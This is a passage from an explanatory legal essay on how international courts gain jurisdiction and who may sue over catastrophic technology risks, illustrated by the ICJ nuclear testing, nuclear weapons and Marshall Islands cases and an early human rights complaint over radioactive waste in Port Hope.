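# International Courts and Catastrophic Technology Risks: Who Can Bring a Case, and Where

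## How international courts obtain jurisdiction and who may bring a case

States create international courts and tribunals, nearly always by treaty, to decide disputes under international law. The best known is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, which hears disputes between states. Others deal with the law of the sea, trade, human rights or international crimes. Since the 1970s, governments and private citizens have brought cases to several of these courts over technologies whose worst effects had not yet happened, including nuclear tests, plutonium fuel and genetically modified crops. Lawyers have begun to ask whether these courts could also hear disputes over artificial intelligence.

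A catastrophic risk is a possibility, often of unknown probability, of harm to all or a very large part of humanity. Courts handle such risks badly because an ordinary lawsuit concerns damage that has already happened. The claimant proves who caused it, and the court orders payment. A claim over a catastrophic risk has to be brought before the damage occurs, since afterwards there may be nobody left to compensate. The claimant must therefore prove the probability of harm, and judges have little basis for a decision when experts' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. It is also hard to establish who may sue over a danger to everyone, because most rules on this depend on what distinguishes the claimant from other people.

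### Consent

Unlike a national court, which can summon anyone within its territory, an international court depends on the consent of states for its jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to decide a case. All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the Court, but joining the Statute does not mean agreeing to be sued. A state must consent to that separately, usually in one of three ways.

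Two states can jointly refer an existing dispute to the Court by special agreement. This works well for border disputes, but a state accused of endangering the rest of the world has little reason to sign such an agreement.

States can also consent to jurisdiction through a clause in a treaty. Article IX of the Genocide Convention, for instance, lets one party take another to the ICJ over the Convention's meaning or application. Such a clause covers only disputes about its own treaty, and states can often opt out of it when they join. In March 2025, Sudan brought a case accusing the United Arab Emirates of violating the Convention in Darfur, but the Emirates had opted out of Article IX through a reservation. In *Speech of HE Mr Iwasawa Yuji*, an address he gave as President of the Court, Iwasawa (2025) explained that the judges expressed deep concern about the tragedy in Sudan but found that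 they manifestly lacked jurisdiction, and removed the case from the list two months after Sudan filed it. The Emirates remained bound by the Convention, but Sudan could not take them to the ICJ over it.

The third form is the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Statute. A state that makes a declaration under it accepts in advance the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general with any other state that has made one. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 such declarations, from fewer than 40 percent of UN members, and found at least one substantive reservation in 58 of them. Among the permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force, so the optional clause does not cover the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

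Canada's record, which Penny traces, shows how much a state can exclude from a court's jurisdiction through a reservation. In 1970, while introducing controls on pollution in Arctic waters, Canada excluded disputes about marine pollution near its coasts from its declaration. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the House of Commons that Canada would not litigate "vital issues where the law is either inadequate or non-existent". Canada did not want judges involved even though it was the party trying to prevent harm. A new technology will usually raise issues of the kind Trudeau described.

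In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its enforcement measures against fishing vessels in part of the north-west Atlantic from its acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, two days before the law behind those measures took effect. Canadian officials seized a Spanish trawler the following year. Spain sued, but the ICJ upheld the exclusion without deciding whether the seizure was lawful. Since 2023 Canada has also required six months' written notice of any suit, while keeping its right to change the declaration with immediate effect. A government that receives such a notice can therefore withdraw its consent before the case begins. The United Kingdom made a similar declaration in 2017 and Latvia in 2019, so the number of states that accept compulsory jurisdiction in practice is somewhat below 74.

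In a rarer fourth route, a state sues first and hopes that the other side will agree afterwards. Mali tried this against Algeria in September 2025 over the destruction of a military drone. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025), the Court passed the application on to Algeria but did not enter it in its list of cases, since there is no case unless Algeria consents.

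### Judgments and advisory opinions

The optional clause and similar provisions allow contentious cases, which are disputes between parties that end in a binding judgment. The judgment is final, and under Article 59 of the Statute it binds only the parties, and only in that case. A ruling against one state that runs a dangerous programme would not bind a second state with an identical programme, though the second state's lawyers would take note of it.

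An advisory opinion is a court's non-binding answer to a legal question from an authorised body. It requires no defendant, state consent or proof of injury, although the ICJ may decline to answer. According to Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Assessing the Role of International Judicial Advisory Opinions*, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council can put any legal question to the ICJ, while other UN organs and specialised agencies can ask only about matters within their own field. A single state cannot request an opinion itself, but it can seek votes in the General Assembly for a request. Vanuatu did so on climate change, and the General Assembly adopted its request without opposition in March 2023.

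Other courts have their own rules for requesting advisory opinions. Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu founded a commission of small island states by treaty in 2021, and in December 2022 the commission put a climate question to the law of the sea tribunal. Governments can put questions directly to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, as Chile and Colombia did. For a small country with no treaty clause to rely on, an advisory opinion may be the only way to get a court to address a global danger, but it would not be binding.

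### The forums compared

| Forum | Who can bring a claim | Against whom | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | States; authorised UN organs and agencies for advisory opinions | A state that has consented | Judgments bind the parties; advisory opinions bind no one |
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | Parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea; in seabed-mining disputes also mining contractors | Another party, usually if both have chosen the tribunal; for some urgent measures, without that choice | Judgments and provisional measures bind the parties; advisory opinions bind no one |
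| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations that claim to be victims; member states | Any of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe | Judgments bind the losing state; a committee of governments supervises compliance |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | The Inter-American Commission, which receives petitions from individuals and associations; states parties | A state that has accepted the court's jurisdiction | Judgments bind the losing state; advisory opinions are formally non-binding |
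| UN Human Rights Committee | Individuals who claim to be victims | A state party to the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | "Views", which have no formal binding force |
| World Trade Organization panels | Member governments | Another member | Reports bind once the members adopt them; a loser can block adoption by appealing to the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019 |
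| Arbitration | Whoever the treaty or contract names: states, sometimes companies | The other party to the agreement | Awards bind the parties |
| International Criminal Court | The Prosecutor, after a referral by a state party or the Security Council, or with the judges' permission | Individuals accused of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or aggression | Verdicts bind the accused; states parties must cooperate |

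In arbitration, the parties choose the arbitrators. Some treaties make arbitration compulsory. The law of the sea convention, for example, makes it the default when two states have not chosen the same court. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), which despite its name is mainly an office that administers tribunals formed for each case, handled 251 cases in 2025. Companies can be claimants or defendants before some arbitral tribunals, but not before the ICJ.

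### Which states may sue

Consent determines whether a court can hear a case between two states, but the claimant must also have standing, which is the right to bring that particular claim. Standing is part of admissibility, the conditions other than jurisdiction that a claim must meet before a court examines its substance.

Traditionally, a state could bring a case only if it had suffered a special injury, meaning damage to itself or its nationals, or the breach of a duty owed to it in particular. The ICJ applied this rule in 1966, when Ethiopia and Liberia had sued South Africa over apartheid in what is now Namibia. The judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided the case against the two claimants on the ground that they had no legal interest of their own in the matter. The Court added that international law at the time did not recognize the *actio popularis*, a claim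 brought in the public interest by someone with no special injury. Under that rule, no state would have standing to sue over a danger that threatened all states equally.

The International Court of Justice changed direction four years later in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain)* (1970). Belgium sought compensation for Belgian shareholders in Barcelona Traction, a company incorporated in Canada that had gone through bankruptcy in Spain. The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, but its reasoning distinguished duties that a state owes to another state from duties that it owes "towards the international community as a whole". It wrote of the second kind that "all States can be held to have a legal interest in their protection". The legal scholar Ardit Memeti traces the first appearance of the concept of obligations *erga omnes*, duties owed to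 all, to this passage. The Court gave aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. Belgium's claim involved none of them, so the passage was a dictum, a remark that the decision did not need, and no claimant gained standing through it for four decades.

Belgium itself eventually benefited from this idea. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, was living in Senegal, accused of torture and other crimes. In 2009 Belgium sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice under the Convention against Torture for neither trying nor extraditing him. Belgium could have pointed to a special interest, because it had requested his extradition, but the Court found it unnecessary to consider this. It held that every party to the Convention has a common interest in the others' compliance and may therefore invoke a breach. Lawyers call duties owed to all the parties to a treaty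 *erga omnes partes*. In *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), the Court ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

The Gambia brought the first clean test of the principle, since Belgium had that possible interest to fall back on. In November 2019 this small West African state, backed by the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, no uninjured state had brought a case under that treaty before. Myanmar objected that a common interest in a treaty does not give a state the right to sue, that the victims were not Gambians, and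 that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had taken in the refugees but had entered a reservation to Article IX. It also warned that disputes would multiply if states could sue on behalf of strangers.

In July 2022 the International Court of Justice rejected all of this by fifteen votes to one, with Judge Xue dissenting. It held that any party to the Convention may sue any other for breach of these duties, whether or not it has a special interest and whatever the nationality of the victims. The reasoning most useful for catastrophic risk is that if the law required a special interest, in many situations no state could make a claim. The judges were thinking of governments that attack their own people, where no foreign state is injured. The argument is at least as strong for a danger that threatens everyone, though the Court has not yet applied it to a technological risk in a contentious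 case.

The case also showed that a state like The Gambia can win reparation for victims elsewhere. On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide, by nine votes to six according to Bajpai's *Standing Is Not Representation* (2026). The Court ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely and to compensate them, with the amount to be set in a later phase. *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), by Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig on EJIL: Talk!, identifies this as the first time the Court ordered reparation at the request of a state not itself injured. The day after the judgment, Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment", AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

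A duty owed to all states does not by itself give a court jurisdiction. The ICJ could hear The Gambia's case because Myanmar had never opted out of Article IX of the Genocide Convention, but it could not hear Sudan's case, which relied on the same treaty and the same kind of duty. A case can also fail because it involves a state that has not consented to the court's jurisdiction. In 1991 Portugal sued Australia over its treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. As the United Nations International Law Commission recalled in 2025, the ICJ's 1995 judgment accepted that the right of peoples to self-determination is owed to all, but the court declined to decide the case because it would have had to judge Indonesia, which had not consented. A claim about a technology that several countries develop together could fail for the same reason.

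### Which individuals may sue

Individuals cannot appear before the ICJ, so they must rely on human rights treaties to bring a case. Many people can apply under these treaties, but the admissibility requirements are strict. Roughly 700 million people live in the states under the European Court of Human Rights, and any of them may apply to it without a government's permission. In 2009, the Court was declaring more than 90 percent of applications inadmissible.

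For catastrophic risk, the most important limit on who may bring a case is victim status, the rule that an applicant must be personally affected by the alleged violation. Applicants can sometimes complain before the harm happens, for example when a state is about to extradite them to a country where they are likely to be tortured. Such an applicant can point to a decision that names them, but someone who fears an accident that would kill everyone cannot. The more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to show that it concerns them in particular.

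Human rights bodies also generally refuse public-interest claims. Applicants cannot challenge a law or policy in the abstract. An association applying to the European Court must normally complain about violations of its own rights, not those of its members or the public, though the Court relaxed this rule for climate associations in 2024. Any person or group may petition the Inter-American Commission on someone else's behalf, but there must be identifiable victims. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights accepts complaints in the public interest.

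A person must also exhaust domestic remedies, which means using the available national courts, up to the highest, before turning to an international body. An applicant may skip a remedy that has no prospect of working, but must show why. The rule makes sense for a prisoner or an evicted tenant, because national judges may well correct the wrong. But when the complaint is about a machine that will start running next month, going through the national courts can take all the time left before it starts.

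Even a clear victim may be unable to bring a case because of where they live. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state owes its duties to people within its "jurisdiction". Here the word essentially covers people on the state's territory and some whom it controls abroad, for example in an occupied area or in the custody of its soldiers, rather than a court's power to decide. A resident of Kenya who fears a laboratory in Germany would, on the usual reading, fall outside the treaty. The Inter-American Court took a broader view in a 2017 advisory opinion, reasoning that when environmental damage crosses a border, the people affected there come under the jurisdiction of the state that controls the activity. The European Court has not followed it, so most of the people whom a European technology might endanger have no claim in Strasbourg.

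### Acting before the harm

Provisional measures are binding orders to protect rights while a case is pending; the European Court of Human Rights calls them interim measures. For a catastrophic risk, they may matter more than the judgment because they come much sooner. In its case against Myanmar, The Gambia obtained provisional measures about ten weeks after filing and a judgment after seven years. To get them from the ICJ, as Iwasawa sets out, a claimant must show a basis on which the Court at least appears to have jurisdiction, a plausible right, and a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to that right before the final decision. Irreparability is easy to argue when the feared harm is a catastrophe, but it is much harder to show that the risk is real and imminent if nobody knows the probability. States do not always obey these orders. According to the IIMM, the UN's investigative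 mechanism for Myanmar, the Court found in 2026 that Myanmar had violated its 2020 order to preserve evidence.

Due diligence is a state's duty to make appropriate efforts to prevent harm, so a state that regulated and inspected properly has met it even if an accident happens. Whether a state can breach this duty before any harm occurs depends on the field of law. In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide begins once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but that a state breaches it only if genocide then takes place. Environmental law allows earlier claims. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a border river without first assessing the environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A missing risk assessment is therefore probably the most promising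 basis for a claim over a danger that has not materialised.

A claimant can use the precautionary principle to answer the defence that the science is not settled. Its standard wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN environment conference. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not specify how likely the damage must be or which side has to prove what, and states disagree about whether it binds them outside the treaties that contain it.

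## Nuclear tests and nuclear weapons before the International Court of Justice

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France had exploded bombs there in six of the previous seven years, mainly at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia some 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Small amounts of fallout reached much of the southern hemisphere. Nobody could say with confidence whether it would make anyone in Australia ill, so the claimants had to argue from possible harm.

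### France's atmospheric tests

France had accepted the optional clause, but its 1966 declaration excluded disputes over "activities connected with national defence". Australia therefore invoked a second basis of jurisdiction, the General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, a 1928 League of Nations treaty that both countries had joined in 1931. France replied by letter that this treaty had lapsed with the League and that the 1966 exclusion plainly covered its tests. It then refused to take part in the proceedings, appointing no representative and filing no pleadings, and asked the judges to strike the case from the list.

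*Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* went ahead without France. In 1973, the International Court of Justice found that the two bases Australia cited appeared at first sight to support jurisdiction, and it ordered provisional measures by eight votes to six. It made a parallel order for New Zealand.

The Court's handling of scientific doubt helped the claimants. France pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisory committee had reported between 1967 and 1972 that the fallout was no danger to health. Australia answered that any deposit was potentially dangerous and any resulting injury irreparable. The Court did not try to settle this disagreement. It considered it sufficient that the evidence, which included reports by a UN scientific committee, did not rule out Australia later proving irreparable damage. A claimant today has to show a real and imminent risk, which is much harder.

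The Court, however, protected only Australia's claim to keep fallout off its own territory, and told France to avoid tests that deposited any there. It ordered nothing on Australia's claim that all states had a right to be free from atmospheric tests by anyone, or on its complaint about pollution of the high seas. A country that feared nuclear testing in general but had no fallout on its soil would have found little in the order to rely on.

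France continued its atmospheric tests, with one series in July and August 1973 and another from June to September 1974. Australia reported fallout from both and accused France of a "clear and deliberate breach". It was still disputed whether provisional measures were binding, and the Court did not hold that they were until 2001, in a different case.

In January 1974 France also withdrew its consent to future cases by denouncing the 1928 treaty and terminating its optional clause declaration. It has not made another declaration since. France was not among the 27 member states that the Council of Europe (2017) listed as accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The withdrawal did not affect the two pending cases, because the Court judges consent as of the day a claimant files.

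In 1974 France began to announce that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. On 8 June the president's office stated that France would be ready to move its tests underground after that summer's series. In July the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister twice ruled out any for 1975.

The International Court of Justice (1974) used France's public statements to end Australia's case. It held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state replies or offers anything in return. The Court found that France had promised the whole world to stop testing in the atmosphere, which was what Australia wanted, so Australia's claim "no longer has any object". The vote was nine to six, and New Zealand's case ended in the same way. The Court never decided whether it had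 jurisdiction or whether the tests were legal.

Australia had not accepted the French statements as a promise, and its attorney-general had complained to the judges that the June announcement was no "firm, explicit and binding undertaking". The Court treated his complaint as evidence that such an undertaking would satisfy Australia, then found that France had given one, partly through later statements on which the Court did not invite the parties to comment. Four of the six dissenters wrote jointly that Australia had also asked for a declaration that the tests were unlawful, which a promise to stop could not give it. Their objection mattered in practice, because China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and such a declaration would have been awkward for it too.

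It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit influenced France's decision to move its nuclear tests underground. The president's office attributed the move to the stage the weapons programme had reached. Judge Forster, who voted with the majority, called it a technical step that was due anyway. But France had refused in early 1973 to promise any end to the tests, and it announced the change less than a month before the hearings of July 1974. The litigation probably affected how publicly France committed itself more than it affected the test programme. The Court turned remarks at press conferences into a legal obligation, and France complied with it.

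### New Zealand's attempt to reopen the case

The 1974 judgments allowed the claimant to ask the Court to examine the situation if anything affected the "basis" of the judgment, even though France had denounced the 1928 treaty. New Zealand invoked this passage on 21 August 1995, two months after President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of eight underground tests. A new case would have required French consent, which no longer existed, so New Zealand had to present its complaint as a continuation of the old one.

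New Zealand argued that in 1974 everyone had assumed underground testing was safe. Since then, it said, scientists had gathered evidence that repeated explosions had weakened Mururoa atoll, and that another might split it and release its accumulated radioactive waste into the ocean. New Zealand also argued that the precautionary principle reversed the burden of proof, so France had to show in advance, through an environmental impact assessment, that the tests would not contaminate the sea. France submitted its own data to show that the tests were harmless, and insisted that the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

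France exploded the first device on 5 September, six days before the hearing opened.

In *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), the International Court of Justice dismissed New Zealand's request by twelve votes to three. It held that the 1974 judgment was based on France's promise about atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could affect it. New Zealand argued that its original application had covered contamination from every kind of nuclear testing, but the Court had read the claim more narrowly in 1974 and declined to reopen that reading. The Court therefore never assessed the evidence about the atoll or ruled on the precautionary principle. Stephen Tokarz titled his article on the order *A golden opportunity dismissed*. Australia and four Pacific island states had asked to join the proceedings, and the Court dismissed their requests along with New Zealand's.

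France ended the series in January 1996 after six of the eight planned tests, amid boycotts of French goods and protests from governments around the Pacific. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The Court had not ordered France to do anything, so France must have stopped early because of politics and because the programme was nearly finished. Residents of French Polynesia, who lived far closer to the explosions, complained separately under a human rights treaty.

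### The two advisory requests of 1996

Peace campaigners had meanwhile found a procedure that did not require any nuclear power's consent, the advisory opinion. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), associations of lawyers, physicians and peace activists formed the World Court Project, which pressed for such an opinion on nuclear weapons. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its international obligations, given the effects on health and the environment. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Court dealt with both requests on 8 July 1996.

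The International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. Its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* set out three conditions for a request from a specialised agency: the agency must have authority to request opinions, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The request failed the third condition. The organisation may study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare health services for them, but those effects are the same whether or not an attack is lawful. The Court therefore held that legality was outside the organisation's field and belonged to the United Nations, which has general powers. An early appraisal, *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, noted that the United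 States and other governments had argued the same. After this ruling, an agency worried about a dangerous technology would do better to ask about its own tasks in dealing with the danger than about whether states may use the technology.

No such limit applied to the General Assembly. According to the Court's overview of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 28 states filed written statements and 22 spoke at the hearings. The judges voted thirteen to one to answer the request, with Judge Oda against, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

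The judges voted separately on each part of their answer. They found unanimously that no rule of international law specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule bans them completely. Any use would have to comply with the UN Charter's limits on force and with humanitarian law, which protects civilians and restricts how war is fought.

The Court stated in the first of the disputed paragraph's two sentences that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to humanitarian law. In the second, it said that it "cannot conclude definitively" whether this also holds "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival is at stake (International Court of Justice, *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, 1996). Only fourteen judges sat, because one had died during the proceedings, and they split seven to seven. President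 Mohammed Bedjaoui carried the paragraph with his casting vote, the first that a president had needed in an advisory case.

The vote was tied, and the seven judges who opposed the paragraph did so for different reasons. Judge Higgins thought a court must not declare itself unable to state the law. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma considered nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Ten of the fourteen judges, these three and the seven who supported the paragraph, therefore held that using nuclear weapons is at least generally illegal.

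In this paragraph of its opinion, the Court did not decide whether a state fighting for its survival may use nuclear weapons. It also did not define survival or settle who decides when it is at stake, and it is unclear whether a nuclear power could invoke the survival of an ally. John Burroughs, an American lawyer who has worked on the subject for decades, discussed the gap at an anniversary conference in The Hague. *Remarks of John Burroughs* (2026) notes that the majority also expressly left aside reprisals and deterrence. Burroughs suspects a common reason, that the judges were not ready to call it illegal to deter a nuclear attack with nuclear arms. The Court therefore left open the case that matters most to nuclear-armed governments, which usually justify their arsenals as insurance against threats to national survival.

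Doubts about the danger do not explain the silence, because the judges wrote that nuclear weapons have "the potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". A court can hardly acknowledge a catastrophic risk more clearly, yet only three of the fourteen judges held that every use of these weapons is forbidden.

The judges did agree unanimously on another point, which the General Assembly had not asked about. Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The Court found that states must also bring such negotiations "to a conclusion", so the duty includes reaching a result as well as attending talks. The General Assembly has called on states every year since to fulfil this duty.

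### The Marshall Islands and the missing dispute

The Marshall Islands, a very small state, sought a binding judgment on the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The United States had tested nuclear weapons there from 1946 to 1958, while it administered the islands for the United Nations. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed nine applications at the Court, one against each state it believed to possess nuclear weapons, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. It asked the Court to order the United Kingdom, for example, to comply within a year. It did not ask for compensation.

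The Court never entered six of the applications in its list. China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had no optional clause declaration in force, and none consented to a hearing when the Marshall Islands invited them to. The Court could proceed only against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, which had made declarations. The Marshall Islands had deposited its own declaration exactly one year before it sued, because the British declaration excluded claimants that had accepted the clause less than twelve months before suing.

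In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the United Kingdom raised five objections. Two relied on reservations in the optional clause declarations. A third was that the International Court of Justice could not judge British disarmament policy in the absence of the other nuclear powers, and a fourth was that a judgment would have no practical effect. The Court upheld the fifth, that there was no dispute between the United Kingdom and the Marshall Islands when the case began, and did not rule on the others.

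The optional clause covers "legal disputes", and judges had long understood a dispute as a disagreement on law or fact in which one side positively opposes the other's claim. The 2016 judgment also required evidence that the defendant "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the claimant opposed its views. This must be true by the day of filing, because otherwise the defendant would have had no chance to react before being sued. The claimant need not have sent a formal protest or given notice of its plan to sue.

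The Marshall Islands offered four kinds of evidence, and the majority rejected all of them:

- **Public statements.** At the United Nations in September 2013, its foreign minister had urged all nuclear powers to intensify their efforts. The judges read this as encouragement and found no accusation in it. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands did declare that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But the United Kingdom had not attended, the conference concerned the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the statement did not identify anything that Britain in particular had done wrong.
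- **The lawsuit itself.** The Court held that an application cannot create the dispute on which it depends.
- **Votes at the United Nations.** In December 2013 the Marshall Islands had voted for a resolution demanding urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, and the United Kingdom against. The Court answered that such resolutions contain many propositions, so that a vote does not reveal a state's position on each.
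- **British conduct.** Britain was renewing its nuclear weapons and maintained that this was lawful. Without a specific accusation beforehand, the judges found, this did not show that it knew of any opposing claim.

The Court also remarked that senior British officials had visited the Marshall Islands before the case and that nobody there had raised the matter with them.

The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham decided it with his casting vote. The votes in the cases against India and Pakistan were nine to seven, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*.

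Judge James Crawford pointed out in his dissent that neither the International Court of Justice nor its predecessor had ever rejected a case outright because no dispute existed at the time of filing. He regarded the awareness requirement as new, as did Judge Sebutinde in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sebutinde*. Vice-President Yusuf accepted the result for India and Pakistan but not for the United Kingdom. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, he complained that the majority had failed to distinguish between the three cases. He thought that the awareness requirement had no basis in earlier judgments, and that a dispute that existed in an early form before the application could develop fully during the proceedings. Judge Tomka agreed with the dissenters that there was a dispute, but voted to end the case because he did not think the Court could assess one nuclear power's duty to negotiate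 without the others taking part in the proceedings.

Critics argue that the judgment rewards silence, because a government that stays away from a conference and ignores general accusations can later deny that it knew of any claim, whereas a reply would have helped to prove the dispute. The Court accepts that silence can be evidence where a state ought to respond, but it held that a statement as general as the one in Nayarit did not call for a response. Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez, a law lecturer in New Zealand, wrote in *The International Law Gaze* that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". He saw in the judgment the same reluctance that the Court had shown in 1974.

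The criticism about silence is fair, but a claimant can easily avoid the defect by writing to the defendant, naming the conduct and the rule, and waiting for a reply. The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note a month before it sued in 2019, and the Court found that a dispute existed. The greater difficulty is that the letter, like Canada's notice rule, gives the government time to withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

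### Britain's new reservation and the opinion at thirty

The Marshall Islands could in principle have sent the letter and sued Britain again. On 22 February 2017, less than five months after the judgment, the British government made this nearly impossible with a new declaration. The declaration, reproduced in the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), requires a claimant to give six months' notice, which Canada later demanded too. It also excludes any claim connected with nuclear weapons or nuclear disarmament unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the NPT (China, France, Russia and the United States) have consented to jurisdiction and are parties to the same case. None of the four accepts the optional clause.

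In *International Court of Justice*, a statement to Parliament, the minister responsible, Duncan (2017), openly presented the government's changes to its declaration as a response to the Marshall Islands case and argued that nobody could meaningfully judge British nuclear policy "in isolation". He also mentioned that the declaration, which had excluded repeated disputes, now excluded repeated claims as well. The old wording might not have stopped a second attempt to bring the case, because the Court had found that there was no dispute in 2014.

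BASIC, a London think tank on nuclear policy, objected that the exclusion covers much more than disarmament talks. According to BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons*, it would prevent a case even if Britain fired nuclear weapons at a country that had none, which follows from the exclusion's text. The minister's argument, which resembles Judge Tomka's, has some force for a duty to negotiate, because no state can negotiate alone, but it doesn't justify excluding cases about a nuclear attack, which a single state can carry out.

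France, which had ignored the Court, and Britain, which had appeared and won, both responded to litigation by making it harder for anyone to sue them again. Neither gave up nuclear weapons or stopped modernising them, and in 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, after earlier planning to reduce it to 180. The world's arsenals are much smaller than in the 1980s, but the cuts began a decade before the 1996 opinion, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow and unilateral decisions by each. In these cases the Court made French policy on atmospheric tests harder to reverse, but there is little sign that it changed anything else a nuclear power did with its weapons.

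Lawyers disagree about how much this counts against the advisory opinion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Legality of Nuclear Weapons* concludes that it "has had little impact". Burroughs defended the opinion's legal content at a conference in The Hague marking its thirtieth anniversary in July 2026. He was not a neutral observer, having been one of the Marshall Islands' counsel, but his reading is careful. He stressed that the Court requires states to achieve nuclear disarmament as well as negotiate about it, and that this duty does not have to wait for general disarmament. Russia had come close to asserting the opposite at that year's NPT review conference. Burroughs also argued that the duty applies to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT. He conceded that the Court never said this expressly, and inferred it from the judges' reliance on unanimous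 General Assembly resolutions.

Burroughs also noted that the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change cites the nuclear opinion for the rule that states must prevent significant environmental harm, including global harm and not only harm that crosses from one country into another. This may prove to be the nuclear opinion's most useful influence on the law. A claimant seeking a binding ruling against Britain on the disarmament duty, however, would now have to bring all five of the NPT's nuclear powers before the Court together.

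## People who complained of nuclear tests and reactors

Between 1980 and 2005, people in Canada, French Polynesia, the Netherlands and Switzerland filed complaints under human rights treaties over radioactive waste, bomb tests, nuclear strategy and reactors. All of them lost, most before anyone had examined how great the danger was.

### Radioactive waste in Port Hope

From 1945 to 1952 Eldorado Nuclear, a company owned by the Canadian government, dumped radioactive waste in Port Hope, a town of 10,000 people in Ontario. Residents used some of it to build their houses without knowing what it was. A federal regulator later cleared the waste from about 400 locations, but then the new dumps outside the town stopped accepting waste. Some 200,000 tons stayed in Port Hope at eight "temporary" sites, one of them about 100 yards from the public swimming pool.

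In April 1980 the chair of a local environmental group, identified as E.H.P., complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the waste threatened the right to life. She acted for herself, for 129 residents who had authorised her, and for the present and future generations of Port Hope. In its 1982 decision, which Robb reproduces in *International Environmental Law Reports*, the Committee accepted her standing to act for herself and the residents. It therefore saw no need to decide whether anyone can complain on behalf of future generations, and treated her mention of them as "an expression of concern".

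The complaint was inadmissible because E.H.P. had not exhausted domestic remedies. She could have sued the owners of the sites for an order to remove the waste, or asked a court to rule on the regulator's duties. She argued that this would be pointless because radiation injuries take years to appear and are hard to prove, a court victory would not create a new dump, and nobody could sue in Canada for people not yet born. Canada answered that she could not call the courts too slow when she had never started a case. The Committee agreed with Canada and noted that she could now also invoke the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which had come into force two years after she complained.

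She lost on procedural grounds, and could in principle have fixed the problem by going to court first. The Committee readily accepted her victim status, since the waste lay beside people's homes and, by her account, emissions exceeded official safety levels. The federal government and local municipalities did not agree on a permanent clean-up until 2001.

### Nuclear weapons in the Netherlands

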